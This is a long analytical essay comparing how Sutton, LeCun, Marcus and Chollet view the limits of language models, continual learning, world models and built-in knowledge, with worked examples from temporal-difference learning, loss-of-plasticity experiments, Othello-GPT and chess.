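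These examples weaken an argument Sutton made in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. In mathematics and programming, a separate program can do much of that evaluation.

They also weaken the argument as a whole. A model that developers have trained on checkable tasks has had a goal, a ground truth and experience of the results of its actions. Sutton is still right that people chose the tasks and that the learning stopped when the developers released the model. Patel grants the first point when he restates Sutton's case and calls the training tasks "human furnished playgrounds".

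The two also disagreed about generalisation. Sutton said that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the training problems but doesn't favour one that also works on new problems. If a model generalises well, he credits the researchers who kept trying designs until one did. Patel replied that programming agents increasingly choose designs that engineers like, although many other designs would meet the specification. Sutton again answered that people had adjusted the models until they worked. That may be true, but the resulting ability is just as useful.

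Poor generalisation is also a problem for Sutton's own approach. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind's MuZero, a reinforcement-learning system, needed separate training for each game. Sutton said that its designers had never aimed for a single agent that plays them all. He said that a person has only one world, and that chess and Atari games are different situations within it. But he admitted, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere."

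### A lifelong stream

In Sutton's alternative there is no separate training phase. The agent senses something, acts and receives a reward, and this continues for its whole life. Its knowledge consists of predictions about this stream of events, so it can test them against what comes next. As he described it to Patel, the agent has four parts:

- The policy chooses what to do in the current situation.
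- The value function estimates how much reward is still to come, which gives the agent a number for how well things are going.
- Perception turns what the agent senses into a representation of its current situation.
- The transition model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a certain action. This covers physics, but also larger matters such as how to travel from California to Edmonton.

Sutton says an animal's reward is roughly pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He would add a reward for understanding its surroundings better.

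Rewards may come very late. Patel's example was the founder of a start-up who may wait ten years for a payout. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, which he developed in the 1980s and which trains the value function by comparing successive estimates. The basic rule, which Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Reinforcement learning*, is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \right].$$

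Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of a situation, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $r$ is any reward received on the way. The step size $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Take a chess player whose only reward is 1 for a win. Leaving draws aside, the value of a position is the estimated chance of winning. The player puts it at 0.50, captures a piece, and now puts it at 0.70. With no immediate reward, no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes

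$$0.50 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.70 - 0.50) = 0.52.$$

The player has learned something before the game ends. The rise of 0.20 also makes the policy more likely to choose that capture. If the same thing happens in ten games and the later estimate stays at 0.70, the earlier one rises to about 0.63. If the capture turns out to be a trap, the defeats lower the estimate for the position after it, which in turn lowers the earlier estimate. Similarly, a founder who signs a first big customer can learn from that success years before the payout.

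Patel doubts that reward alone carries enough information. A model that writes tens of thousands of tokens and then learns only whether it passed or failed receives at most one bit. A new employee learns far more than that in a morning. Sutton agrees. In his design, the agent does most of this learning through its transition model, which learns from everything the agent senses. The reward is a small but crucial part of what that model has to predict.

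### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his partner at Oak Lab, argue that learning can't stop because the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, a claim they call the big world hypothesis. One reason for this complexity is that the world contains other agents, and as Javed said on Sequoia's podcast, two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. An agent therefore has to use rough approximations, and it does best to fit them to the part of the world it is in. In an MIT lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton called learning during deployment essential for any truly intelligent agent.

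A toy example shows why a limited agent gains from learning. Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict what a customer wants on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of all customers want 0 and half want 1. If the agent must fix its number in advance, the best choice is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 for every customer. Now suppose the agent can move its number a tenth of the way towards each answer it observes, and it works in an office where everyone wants 1. Even if it starts at 0, its squared error after 20 customers is only about 0.015. It does worse than the fixed agent with the first few customers but soon does better, without extra memory.

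The hypothesis is a good argument for adapting during use, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. The number in the example could just as well be stored as a note in a language model's context. Sutton told Patel that in a continual learner such information goes into the weights. Javed accepts that context can hold some of it, but thinks deeper changes need new weights. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. It is an open question whether notes and a long context could support a change that large in a machine.

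The hypothesis also explains why Sutton calls synthetic data, which programs or models generate for training other models, "a big mistake". He argues that any program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one. One of the hosts objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers at these companies keep correcting the simulator when it is wrong, and that an agent should build and correct its own. An agent that did this would save human work, but that doesn't make synthetic data a mistake where people are willing to do the work.

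### Loss of plasticity

Developers could let a model learn during use by leaving its training algorithm running, but there are at least two obstacles. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network already knows. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), a *Nature* paper Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated that a standard network also gradually loses its ability to learn anything new after enough training on changing data.

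Their first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They formed pairs from its 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses, and trained a single network to tell one pair apart, then another, and so on for thousands of tasks. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so a drop in accuracy would mean that the network was learning less well. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

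In the second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting was not the issue. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after about 40 kinds. By the end, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

In the third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk through reinforcement learning while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm, which developers have also used to train language models on human preferences, did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

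Inside the networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of one another. The random weights of a new network give it a variety of units to build on, and long training uses this variety up. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring it. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

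where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. Every so often the algorithm resets the least useful unit. The unit gets new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This happens rarely. In the second experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates, and that was enough to prevent the decline.

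Dohare and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. On the ImageNet tasks, performance was still improving after 5,000 tasks with a common technique that keeps the weights small without adding randomness. The technique worked less well for the ant, whose weights became too small for it to commit to a good way of walking.

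The paper also doesn't show that language models would decline in this way, because the researchers didn't test any. A systematic study would have cost too much. In a further experiment with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less of their ability to learn, though even the largest lost some. The researchers also say the problem is not intrinsic to deep learning. Their results explain why developers can't just leave training switched on, but suggest that a modest change to the algorithm might be enough to fix the problem.

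### Continual learning since 2024

Good tests for this research are hard to find. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing test environments change in unnatural ways and don't capture the problem of a small agent in a big world. Continual ImageNet seems open to this criticism, since few real jobs switch abruptly from telling cats from houses to telling stop signs from school buses.

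In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to fix this by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, which is always larger than the agent. They give the agent the goal of finding experiences that it can predict only by learning. They measure its success by comparing its prediction errors with those of a copy that has stopped learning.

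In this setting, an agent that stops learning always falls short of the best it could do. This is not very surprising, because the measure rewards the agent for benefiting from further learning. The experiments are more informative, because ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. Linear networks can't replace ordinary ones, since they can't represent most of what an intelligent system needs to know. But the result suggests that in late 2025 continual learning was still unsolved even on a synthetic task.

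Sutton is more optimistic, and told Sequoia's hosts that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by combining two methods. One is to have the system learn a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrives, so old knowledge would survive. The other is to keep adding new units, as continual backpropagation does. But the 2024 experiments tested the ability to learn new things, and don't show that this combination prevents forgetting. Javed added that developers couldn't apply these algorithms to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton hope to have the improved method working within a couple of years.

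Patel suggests a less drastic approach, in which a model decides when to train on what it has just seen. Researchers have told him that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, works poorly. He says he doesn't know whether his own version would do better.

### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes what agents could do if these problems were solved. Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, programming and science, and that agents will have to generate their own data by acting. They expect agents to have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and to act through sensors, software and machines as well as text. They also expect agents to get rewards from the consequences of their actions and to plan with models of those consequences, perhaps reasoning in ways very different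 from human language.

The most original idea is to base rewards on results. Today a human rater may judge a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would have people bake the cake and report how it tasted. This avoids a limit of judging in advance. Raters will mark down good ideas that they don't recognise as good, so the system can't get far beyond what they already understand.

To decide which results to reward, Silver and Sutton propose a second network that turns a user's wish into a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The system would then use the user's satisfaction to correct the formula over time. They compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games the system, and admit it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It also depends on users noticing what has gone wrong, and they may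 not notice harm to their long-term health for years.

Parts of this programme already exist in language-model agents that run code and operate computers, which Silver and Sutton count as early signs of the new era. They wrote that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" was a strong enough foundation. Sutton was more critical when he announced Oak Lab in July 2026. In a post that Nichols quotes, he wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". Silver has founded his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin say it is building a "superlearner" that will learn everything from its own experience, without imitation.

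### OaK

Sutton calls his design OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that continues until some condition is met, such as walking until one reaches the door. According to the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, all parts of the system learn continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions.

It does this in five stages. Suppose a household robot notices that being next to the refrigerator is often useful. It first constructs a feature, a property of its situation that it can recognise. It then sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, and learns an option that does so from anywhere in the house. Next it learns a model of the option, for instance that it takes 20 seconds and uses little battery power. Finally, it plans with that model, treating "go to the refrigerator" as a single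 step that it can combine with others to form larger abstractions. In *Era of Experience* terms, the robot has found a useful unit of thought without taking it from human language.

Most of this does not exist yet. In galtay's list from another of Sutton's 2025 talks, some of OaK's steps count as done, others need continual deep learning first, and for at least one Sutton had many ideas but no specific proposal. In 2026 he told Sequoia's hosts that nobody in the field had yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, since MuZero did this for board games and Atari. Javed immediately corrected Sutton, adding that no such system had discovered its own abstractions.

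### Squirrels, seals and school

Sutton supports his programme by arguing, as he told Patel, that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour, the way language models learn from text. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown which muscles to use. People do learn in school, but squirrels learn about the world without any schooling. He said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because he sees language as only a thin layer on top.

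Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. A person in the Arctic who wants to live on seal meat has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No one could work all this out alone, so people copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton said he agreed with this account, but still considered such learning a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction.

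On Sequoia's podcast, Sutton rightly pointed out that someone can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move her tongue to say it. Javed added that copying another person's exact movements would produce the wrong sound, because no two mouths are the same. But the child still gets the word from other people. Young zebra finches learn to sing in a similar way. They memorise an adult's song and then practise until their own matches it. The bird finds the movements by trial and error, but imitation supplies the target. A language model's training differs because it supplies the exact output as well as the target.

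Sutton's claim that culture adds little is much less convincing. Squirrels and people share the basic kinds of learning he describes, but only people have built rockets, and they did it using knowledge passed on by others. He seems to have softened his view since the interview. In 2026 he called learning from others "extremely important" and put skilled use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which is more than a thin layer. Javed said their agents should learn from human culture too, as one part of their experience.

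The squirrel may also be a poor guide to the order in which engineers should build abilities. Sutton himself brought up Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for computers, and the reverse. Machines acquired language before they could climb a tree, although language came late in evolution and depends on older abilities.

In later reflections, which he read aloud on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel partly agreed with Sutton. He accepted that people do not learn from culture by predicting tokens, and suggested that training on text might resemble human cultural learning only as planes resemble birds. He also agreed that language models lack continual learning, need far too much data and depend on a limited supply of human text. But he still thinks imitation works well alongside trial and error, and he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors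 based on Sutton's ideas.

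## What the four agree on, and what each means by a world model

In *Game over for pure LLMs* (2025), Gary Marcus counts LeCun and Sutton among the major thinkers who now accept the criticisms of language models that he had been making for years. Five claims recur in what the four say, but they don't all hold each one equally strongly.

| Claim | LeCun | Marcus | Chollet | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
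| More pretraining on text is not enough | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Current systems need far more data than people | For a single task, but not over a lifetime | Agrees | Agrees | Rarely raises it |
| They fail on what is unlike their training | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, but less strongly than before | Agrees, and says it of all deep learning |
| An intelligent system needs a world model | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
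| Language models are useful all the same | Agrees, and for more tasks than in 2024 | Agrees, but distrusts them | Agrees | Agrees |

### Where the agreement is weaker than it looks

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. LeCun says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that researchers will never reach human-level intelligence by "just training on text". Chollet (2025) writes in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk abstract, that large-scale pretraining has "plateaued on true generalization". Sutton argued on Sequoia's podcast that pretraining falls short because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger. He does not oppose scale itself, since he favours methods that keep improving with more computation. The four therefore agree that training on human text is not enough, but they do not agree about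 enlarging AI systems in general. Their shared claim is less controversial than it once was, because developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

The four disagree most about the claim about data. Marcus listed data hunger among ten problems of deep learning in a 2018 paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *The case against deep learning hype* (2018), and Chollet's definition of intelligence counts experience against a system. LeCun agrees when he talks about a single task. In *World Models* (2026), the slides for his Brown University lecture, he points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. But in the same slides he repeats his argument that a four-year-old has already seen more data than a language model. If he is right, people learn new tasks quickly because they have already taken in a lot of data, and so has a language model that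 picks up a task from three examples in its prompt. Sutton's complaint is nearly the opposite of data hunger. He told Patel he expects systems that learn from experience to win because they can get more data than people can supply.

Sutton's criticism of how models handle unfamiliar problems is the broadest, because it includes the networks in his own field. He also told Patel that language models are a poor way to do science, since researchers don't really know what information the models started with. This makes it equally hard to show that a model has generalised well and to show that it has failed on something new.

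Chollet has changed his position on this claim the most, since his foundation now says reasoning models have some ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Yet when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he still said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that AI models were lost in its games because they rely on memorisation and retrieval, whereas "a human is never lost". GPT-6 Astra's results six months later made that explanation hard to defend.

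LeCun has changed his list of what language models can do. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) said they were good for drafting, polishing style and helping with code, but listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among their weaknesses. In his 2026 slides he asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. He now treats mathematics as an example of success and rests more of his case on household tasks.

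Sutton and Chollet are at least as generous, but Marcus is less so. Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" on Sequoia's podcast, and complained that people mistake fluent language for all of intelligence. Chollet's foundation writes in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. In his mid-2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus grants that language models far exceed people in some ways, but adds that nobody should ever fully trust them unless they have robust models of the world.

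### Who said it first

Marcus published his list of ten problems in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which LeCun dismissed at the time as "mostly wrong". In September 2022 LeCun told the technology site ZDNet that current methods were missing essential pieces. Marcus replied a day later in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), which sets passages from the interview beside older passages of his own.

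Some of the paired statements are very close. LeCun said that researchers had built a ladder but wanted to go to the moon, and Marcus had written in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. Others don't match well. Marcus pairs LeCun's view that reinforcement learning will never be enough for intelligence with his own much narrower remark that it was misleading to say such systems had learned concepts.

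Marcus objected to the lack of credit, and to LeCun's statement in the same interview that Marcus was a psychologist who had never contributed anything to AI. He did not accuse LeCun of plagiarism, and thought LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. Marcus's best evidence that LeCun had changed his mind is about symbols. At the end of a 2015 review written with Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun called for new paradigms to replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions. In 2022 LeCun and a co-author wrote that everyone in deep learning considered symbol manipulation necessary for human-like AI. Marcus also recalls that when he said in 2019 that language models lacked cognitive models, LeCun accused him of fighting a rear-guard battle.

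LeCun did not concede. When Marcus later repeated on LinkedIn that LeCun had come to accept his ideas, LeCun asked which idea he meant. Marcus answered at length in *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, and made the charge again in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* after *The Wall Street Journal* profiled LeCun and his new company.

Marcus published many of the criticisms first, but he has a weaker claim to the remedy, world models. He says the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was trying to build predictive world models in the 1990s, and LeCun, in his slides, calls them an old idea from optimal control and cites a method from 1962. The 2022 post also assumes that LeCun's world model is the same as the cognitive model Marcus had been asking for. In his 2025 essay, Marcus admits he isn't clear how LeCun defines "world model".

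His exchange with Sutton was much friendlier. After Sutton's interview with Patel in September 2025, Marcus read a summary of it and wrote that his own name could replace Sutton's with no other changes. Sutton replied publicly, saluting Marcus as the first to take up the fight over the limits of language models. Marcus added the reply to his post and called it "astonishingly gracious".

In the same post, Marcus qualifies the claim: "We very much agree about the problems; less so about the solutions." He would put more weight on neurosymbolic methods and innate structure, and expects Sutton to put more on reinforcement learning. They also differ on the problems more than this suggests. Sutton mainly objects that language models have no goals and stop learning, which are not Marcus's main concerns. Sutton also told Patel that he found neural networks' success at language gratifying because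 simple general methods had beaten symbolic ones, whereas Marcus has argued throughout his career that AI needs symbolic methods.

### One chess position, four world models

Quanta Magazine describes a world model as an AI's internal representation of the environment, which it can use to try out decisions before acting on them. All four skeptics could accept that description, but they would build very different world models.

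In one chess position, White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4, Black has a rook on e8 and a king on h8, and it is White's turn. White can't move the knight, because it stands between the rook and the white king on the same column, and the rules forbid a move that exposes one's own king to capture. This rules out the knight's jump to f6, which looks attractive because it would attack the rook. White must move the king, and Black can then take the knight.

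Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. He also calls these cognitive models, and he thinks even an ant has one, a running estimate of its own position that it uses to walk straight home. For the chess position, the model would list the four pieces with their colours and squares. It would also record whose turn it is and which positions have occurred before, since a position's third occurrence allows a draw. When White's king moves to d2, the program updates the king's square and passes the turn to Black. It applies the rules of chess to the list to work out that the knight can't move.

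For LeCun, a world model is a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation. In a JEPA, the chess position would become a list of numbers, none of which needs to stand for the knight. The encoder may drop the grain of the wooden board, but it has to keep all four pieces because any of them can affect whether a move is legal. LeCun would also like the model to be differentiable, so that a planner can calculate how a slightly different action would change the outcome. This is useful for a robot pushing a cup, but it doesn't apply to knight moves, which are discrete.

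Sutton's world model is his agent's transition model, which predicts the results of actions and which the agent would learn from its own games. Here it would predict that the opponent will reject the knight's jump and that the rook will take the knight after any king move. It would also predict the reward, which here means a poor chance of winning. If this opponent kept overlooking free pieces, the model would come to predict that too, although it doesn't follow from the rules of chess. Marcus's list of pieces could be completely accurate without including that prediction.

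Chollet's foundation lists modelling among the abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* tests, and defines it as turning raw observations into a general model that predicts future states. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that a player has to build a causal model bit by bit, by asking, for example, "what happened when I pressed this button?" In his theory, the nearest equivalent to a world model is a program inferred for the task at hand. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess watches a few games and works out a short set of rules that explains them, including the knight's jump and the ban on exposing one's king. Chollet would care how few games this took, and would give little credit to a system that got the same rules from a thousand chess books.

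Chollet also asks for continual learning, but on a smaller scale than Sutton does. In the same interview, he describes a player who learns one concept on the first level of a game, then reuses it on the second and adds another, all within about ten minutes. Because people do this for decades, with far more complex models in their heads, he said that even a near-perfect score on the games would not amount to human-level intelligence.

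A little notation makes the differences easier to see. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, describes a world model by its possible states $s$, the actions $a$ that an agent can take, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probabilities of the next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t).$$

Marcus's definition is mainly about $s$, the record of the world's current state. LeCun's is about a learned $T$ that works on abstract states, and Sutton's is about a $T$ that the agent keeps correcting throughout its life. Chollet is most interested in how a system builds a new $T$ from a handful of observations. Marcus notes his difference from LeCun in a footnote. He doubts that a function that predicts the next state will suffice for general intelligence, but grants that perhaps any sort of model would count if "state" is read broadly enough.

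### Do language models already have one?

Patel told Sutton that language models have the best world models in AI so far. Sutton disagreed, saying, "You’re mimicking things that have a model of the world: people."

Dubois points out that a language model fits the formula above if the states are texts, each action adds a token, and $T$ returns the longer text. In that sense Patel is right, but a program that adds tokens at random fits the formula too. The interesting question is whether a network that learns from text also learns to represent the things the text is about.

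Othello-GPT is the best-known evidence that it can. Othello is a board game in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In work first published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million games, given only as lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the transformer's internal activity. According to Dubois, Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that even a very simple probe can do this with more than 99% accuracy.

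A probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the transformer uses it. They altered the internal activity until the probe's output matched a different board, and the transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This is strong evidence against Sutton's general argument, because the 20 million games were made of random legal moves, with no human player to mimic, and the network still learned to track the board.

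Othello-GPT comes close to what Marcus means by a world model, since it represents individual squares and updates them after every move. But it recomputes the board from the list of moves each time instead of storing it, and nobody can read the board without a probe. It meets part of LeCun's definition, because adding a move to the list produces a representation of the next position, though the network does not use this to plan. It does not meet Sutton's definition, because it learned from a fixed set of games and then stopped learning. By Chollet's standard, 20 million games is a huge amount of experience for learning a game that a person can pick up in a few minutes.

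Marcus calls this the only solid result of its kind he has seen, and says that as far as he knows nobody has found such a model in a more complicated game. He wrote that in 2025, but a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen, which Dubois cites, had already found the same kind of board representation in a language model trained on chess games. Dubois also cites work showing that Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, represents where places are and when events happened. The Llama result is about stored facts, so it doesn't show that the model can follow a situation as it changes.

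An incoherent world model can also produce accurate predictions. IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes a study that tested this with Othello and directions through New York City. A network with a coherent map should allow the same turns from a corner, whichever route led there. The networks nearly always gave valid moves and directions, but almost all of them failed tests like this. Closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%. Such a network has neither the stable record that Marcus wants nor the ability to predict the results of an unusual action that LeCun wants. The networks that learned from random moves did better than those that learned from good play, because they had seen a wider range of situations. This fits LeCun's and Sutton's view that an agent can discover a lot by trying things that it would miss by watching competent people.

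In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the New York study, applied a similar test to planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

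where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already used this law internally should have needed very few examples. This one predicted the forces badly, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The network might not have needed the law. Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a system that only has to continue an orbit doesn't need to represent forces. It would need to represent them to predict what happens when something new pushes a planet off course. The experiment is therefore evidence against the network having a world model in LeCun's sense, which has to predict the outcome of interventions, and in Chollet's, since the network had found no compact,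 reusable rule. It is weaker evidence against one in Marcus's sense, because a record of where each planet is doesn't have to include a law of motion.

Except for the one on Llama 2, these studies mainly examined networks trained on a single subject. Marcus's evidence comes from general chatbots. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly explained that she can't, but it then made that move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, to make illegal moves after four and six moves. In another example, o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen, the same mistake as moving the knight in the position above.

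These failures show that the models lacked the dependable record of the board that Marcus's definition requires. He accepts that a world model can be incomplete, but it has to be trustworthy. The models may still have had a partly correct representation of the board, since that would also produce illegal moves. The failures don't show that transformers are unable to learn chess properly, because Karvonen's much smaller network almost always played legal moves.

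There is little newer evidence of this kind. *ChessBench* (July 2026), which lists the chatbot Claude.ai as its author, reports that only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, and that giving the model a list of the legal moves raised this to 73%. It concludes that the model lacks an adequate internal representation of the board. But that can't explain why 27% of its moves were still illegal when it only had to pick one from the list. Until somebody repeats the test, the figures are weak support for Marcus.

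Other work from 2026 has language models write the world model as a program. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, argue that world models learned by deep networks need a lot of data and transfer poorly to new situations, while programs written by a language model need much less data. Their method uses wrong predictions to correct the program, much as the Schema harness does. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that its agent can build useful models of the games but does not yet reliably explore, compare alternatives or use those models.

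Such a program is almost exactly what Chollet means by a world model, because the system infers it from a few observations of an unfamiliar game. It also satisfies Marcus if it has explicit variables for the objects and updates them after every action. He could add that the world model is then in the program, not the language model, which supports his case for hybrids. Sutton would like that the system learns from its own mistakes, but would object that the network's weights don't change. LeCun would be the hardest to satisfy. A program that reproduces every cell of the screen does predict the results of actions, but his slides list world simulators first among the things a world model should not be.

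## How much knowledge should be built in

A system needs at least a way of learning before it can learn a world model, and its designers decide what else it starts with. Marcus wants them to build in a good deal, Sutton wants as little as possible, and LeCun and Chollet fall somewhere in between. Their disagreement is partly about words, because "built in" can mean at least four things.

Designers can build in facts and concepts, such as the idea that an object still exists when nobody can see it. They can also build in an architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an eye looks like in each corner. Designers can also build in drives, which determine what a system tries to achieve rather than what it knows. Training on human text gives a model facts that come from people before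 it starts on a task, even though nobody enters them by hand.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent's cognition as a function of four variables:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e).$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate formats in which the agent represents things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would set $r$ and $k$ to zero and reduce $a$ to something like a rule for adjusting weights. Marcus argues that neither $a$ nor $r$ can be zero, citing two classic results: every learner has to generalise in some way from what it has seen, and no way of generalising is best for all problems. So all four skeptics build something in. The equation has no separate term for drives, and human text fits it awkwardly because text is experience while a network trains on it, but works as prior knowledge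 once the same network starts to learn by trial and error.

LeCun explained his view of architecture in a discussion with the linguist Christopher Manning at Stanford in February 2018. Abigail See (2018) moderated and summarised the discussion. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should build in only general methods.

| What is built in | LeCun | Marcus | Chollet | Sutton |
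|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and concepts | None needed, as Marcus reports from their 2017 debate | At least ten kinds, which Marcus listed in 2018 | A few basic notions, which his 2019 paper names | None; Sutton rules out even space and objects |
| Architecture | A "necessary evil", according to See | Plenty, including tree search, as Marcus argued in 2018 | A search through programs with a network to guide it, in his 2023 slides | Only general methods of search and learning, as Sutton wrote in 2019 |
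| Drives | A fixed set of costs, in his 2022 design | Hardly discussed; Marcus lists only an ability to weigh costs and benefits | None; in his 2019 definition each task brings its own score | A reward, with a part for understanding the world, as he told Patel |
| Human text | Too little data to be the foundation, in his 2026 slides | Not enough; *The Next Decade in AI* asks for knowledge that people can inspect | Allowed, but his 2019 formula counts it as a prior | The wrong place to start, as he told Patel |

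### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay is barely more than a page long. It rests on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops producing gains, and can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

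Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. By then they have spent their time building in knowledge, which has often made their methods too complicated to benefit from the new machines.

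Sutton gives four cases. In chess, Deep Blue's 1997 victory relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple shapes such as cylinders, but networks that learned their own features did far better.

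Speech fits the four observations well, but chess is less clear. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that programs like Deep Blue judge positions by features that human experts have crafted. Deep Blue's 1997 win therefore relied on human knowledge as well as search. The paper presents DeepMind's AlphaZero, which did without those features and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading program that used them. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero won by judging positions better, not by searching more. It had learned to do so on thousands of specialised chips, which does support Sutton's thesis.

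Sutton himself mentions an exception in the vision case, where modern networks still use convolution and certain invariances. People built in these assumptions about images, and LeCun is famous for his work on convolution.

Sutton concludes from these cases that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. In his view, they should build in only the methods that let a system discover concepts such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries for itself.

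The third observation is hard to test because "the long run" has no end date. Whenever a general method fails, its supporters can say it needs more computation. Sutton was more modest about the lesson in 2025, when he told Patel it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

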